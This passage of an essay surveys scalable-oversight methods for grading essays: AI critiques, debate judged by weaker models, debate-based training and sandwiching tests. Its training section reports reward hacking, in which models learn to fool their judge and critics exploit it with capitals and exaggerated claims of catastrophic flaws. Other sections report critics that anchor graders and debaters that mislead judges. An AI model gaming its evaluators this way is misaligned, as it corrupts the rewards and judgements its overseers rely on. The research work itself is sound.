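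Despite this gap, the model may not have been able to name a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might have recognised a careless writer's style and guessed that the summary was poor. Among simpler tasks, logic puzzles showed a similar gap, but critiques did better than the model's estimates in addition and reading comprehension. For essay grading, the gap suggests that an empty list of criticisms isn't reliable evidence of quality. These models were far weaker than current ones, and people could evaluate the summaries in about ten minutes, so they needed little help.

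Critiques can make graders less independent. In a small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers rated a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have shown everyone the same real weaknesses, but the paper also raises the possibility that it anchored them, so that they stayed close to the first opinion they saw. If it did, their average would contain little more information than the critique itself. A developer could reduce this risk by giving each grader a different critique, or by asking for a grade before showing the critique.

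*LLM Review* (2026) compared ways for language models to help one another write science fiction. Stories scored higher on all five dimensions of a rubric when the models received independent critiques and did not see one another's revised drafts than when they discussed or debated their drafts. The paper suggests that discussion and debate made the stories more alike because each model kept reading the others' work. A language model applied the rubric, and the models used the critiques to improve their stories, not to compute a reward. Even so, the paper is one of the few recent comparisons of these methods on open-ended writing.

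### Debate

A critique may itself be wrong, and a grader who knows less than the critic may not notice. To address this, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model choose the winner. Suppose an essay claims that shops do better wherever cities ban cars, and the critic replies that the cited study covered only two streets. If that is false, the writer can quote the study. The judge can then check one passage instead of assessing the whole literature.

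Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which judges answered questions about a story they couldn't see, with help from members of New York University's debate team. The judges did significantly better after debates than after consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if only the debaters could see the text. When the judge could see everything, the results were mixed.

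An essay grader may not have read the sources, so a debate over a quotation resembles the hidden-story experiments. But the grader can read the essay's argument, and debate has a weaker record when the judge can read what is being debated.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

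The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debaters → judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: no critic → critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
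| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Simpler instructions for the judge cut the first gain to 7.3 points. The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect. In both of those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what the critic claims. Both conditions held or failed together in only five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

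Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. This is valuable in a reward because approving wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening positions agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. One independent critique may therefore be almost as good as a debate, and it would take less compute.

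That also casts doubt on how far the experiment tests debate. In the discussion of a LessWrong post about the study, *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that a critic who is free to agree is closer to an extra grader than to an opponent. The researchers agreed that their version wasn't adversarial. They also didn't train a model on the resulting rewards, and they left open-ended work for later. They hypothesize that a critic might reveal an inconsistency between distant sections of a piece of writing.

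Debate can also mislead the judge. In earlier experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that when both debaters were confidently wrong, the judge tended to conclude that one of them must be right. Debate between two models changed 21% of the verdicts the judge reached from the answers alone, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. For example, two critics of the promise essay might argue at length about its second premise while both accept a false first premise.

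Tests with human judges are more encouraging, but the effect is modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, chosen so that about half the people would start with a mistaken view. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy made no significant difference. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct judges out of 92, so debate clearly moved people toward the truth, but their final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing.

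A weighted combination of several people's votes gave 65.3%. Among weaker language models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who wants to replace human judges with models would therefore have to test each model first.

### Training against an opponent

Google DeepMind trained a model on rewards from debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The same model learned both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

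Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer training on essays can't tell when quality has peaked.

The critic learned its own way to exploit the judge. According to the researchers' blog post, its critiques used bold and capitals and described solutions as catastrophically flawed. With no length limit, the critic won almost every exchange and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50–150 words, which they acknowledge may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. In 150 words, a critic could identify a misquoted source in the promise essay, but would struggle to show that the sections don't form an argument.

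With an even weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for the judge's weakness, so replies may be useful in training even though they added nothing to the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. All of this work was in mathematics. The blog post names writing quality as a task that has to rely on judgement, and suggests measuring progress on such tasks with a stronger judge that takes no part in training, though the earlier experiments on over-optimisation showed that a stronger judge can be fooled too.

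### Sandwiching

Developers need to test these methods before relying on them where nobody can check the result. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Non-experts try to get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do, using any method except consulting experts or their writings. When the non-experts are satisfied, experts evaluate the result. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and try again. They aim to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can use it when no experts are available.

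Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions in specialised subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. They could chat with an unreliable language model. With its help, they scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. The published results cover only four participants on each task, because the researchers excluded one on each who outscored the model unaided.

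In a version for essays, undergraduates could grade philosophy papers with and without help from critics, while professors graded the same papers separately. The main measure would be the share of the gap between unaided undergraduates and professors that closed with the critics' help, similar to the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments.

Writing offers such a gap only while experts and other readers disagree for good reasons. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a comparison much like the earlier one with models fine-tuned on authors' books. Before fine-tuning, expert judges preferred the human passages for quality 82.7% of the time. After it, experts and ordinary readers both preferred the AI passages, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly. The experts' overall preference then can't show whether help has brought ordinary readers closer to expert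 judgement, because the two groups' preferences already nearly match.

### When nobody can play the expert

If a model writes better than every philosopher and sees more in an essay than any reader, no expert is left to check the results of a sandwiching test. Leike acknowledges that the test is limited to tasks where some experts can be trusted. There are several partial substitutes.

Planted flaws can test a grader without a more capable judge, because the person who planted them knows where they are. They test whether the grader can find known kinds of mistakes, but a better writer may make other kinds. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. For essays, this could mean using old disputes that evidence has since settled, which helps more with economics than with ethics.

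A third substitute is the same person in better conditions. Bowman and colleagues created a gap in ability partly by limiting reading time. Researchers could compare a professor's assisted grade after 20 minutes with the grade the same professor gives after a week with the essay, its sources and colleagues who disagree. The slower grade can still be wrong, but it better approximates what the professor is trying to judge.

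None of these tests covers essays that a grader couldn't judge reliably even after a week's study, so a developer has to extrapolate. If critics help undergraduates grade like graduate students, and graduate students grade like professors, they may also help professors grade above their own level. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, so a method might pass every test on ordinary essays and still fail on these harder ones.

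### The objection from taste

Debate works best when there is a fact for one side to uncover, such as what a story says or whether a program runs. There seems to be no such fact about whether an essay is moving, witty or worth reading. If two critics argue over which of two essays is better, the more skilled arguer may win even when defending the worse essay, and a model trained on the verdicts would learn to write essays that are easy to defend.

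Some developers of these methods recognise the problem. Saunders and colleagues note that critiques may make little sense as a reward for subjective tasks where people's preferences differ. Motwani and colleagues, whose judges compared stories, accept that the true order of creative works "is not always well-defined". *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) supports this view. It used five public datasets to investigate why studies of AI stories reach opposite conclusions, and found that AI stories did well when their features matched what a particular group of readers liked. If so, two readers who disagree about a story may both be right about their own preferences.

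One reply is that the grader's standard can be readers' considered judgement, meaning what they think after reading carefully, hearing what others admire or dislike, and taking time to reflect. This standard doesn't require a fact about quality that is independent of readers, but a first impression can still be wrong by it. For example, a reader who finds an ending arbitrary may change their mind when a critic points out that the first page prepared for it. The critic has found a fact about the text, and the reader has decided how much it matters. Leike describes a similar division of labour as the aim of scalable oversight, with machines doing the intellectual work of evaluation while people express their preferences.

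The standard also helps distinguish debates that give readers insight from those that merely pressure them. Suppose 50 out of 100 readers prefer essay A to essay B, and 70 prefer it after a debate. If 68 still prefer it a month later, after rereading both essays without the critics, the debate probably helped them see something in the essays. If only 52 do, most of the shift probably came from pressure. A developer could then base the reward on the later verdict.

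This only partly answers the objection. Readers may still disagree after reflection, like the groups of graders who had different standards in the study of college essays. A developer then has to choose whose judgement to reward, or train separate models for different readers. Saunders and colleagues suggest that critiques could help here, because people can rank the criticisms they care about without finding them all themselves. A persuasive enough critic might also permanently change readers' taste, and we can't tell that apart from learning to see the essay better just because readers hold the same verdict a month later.
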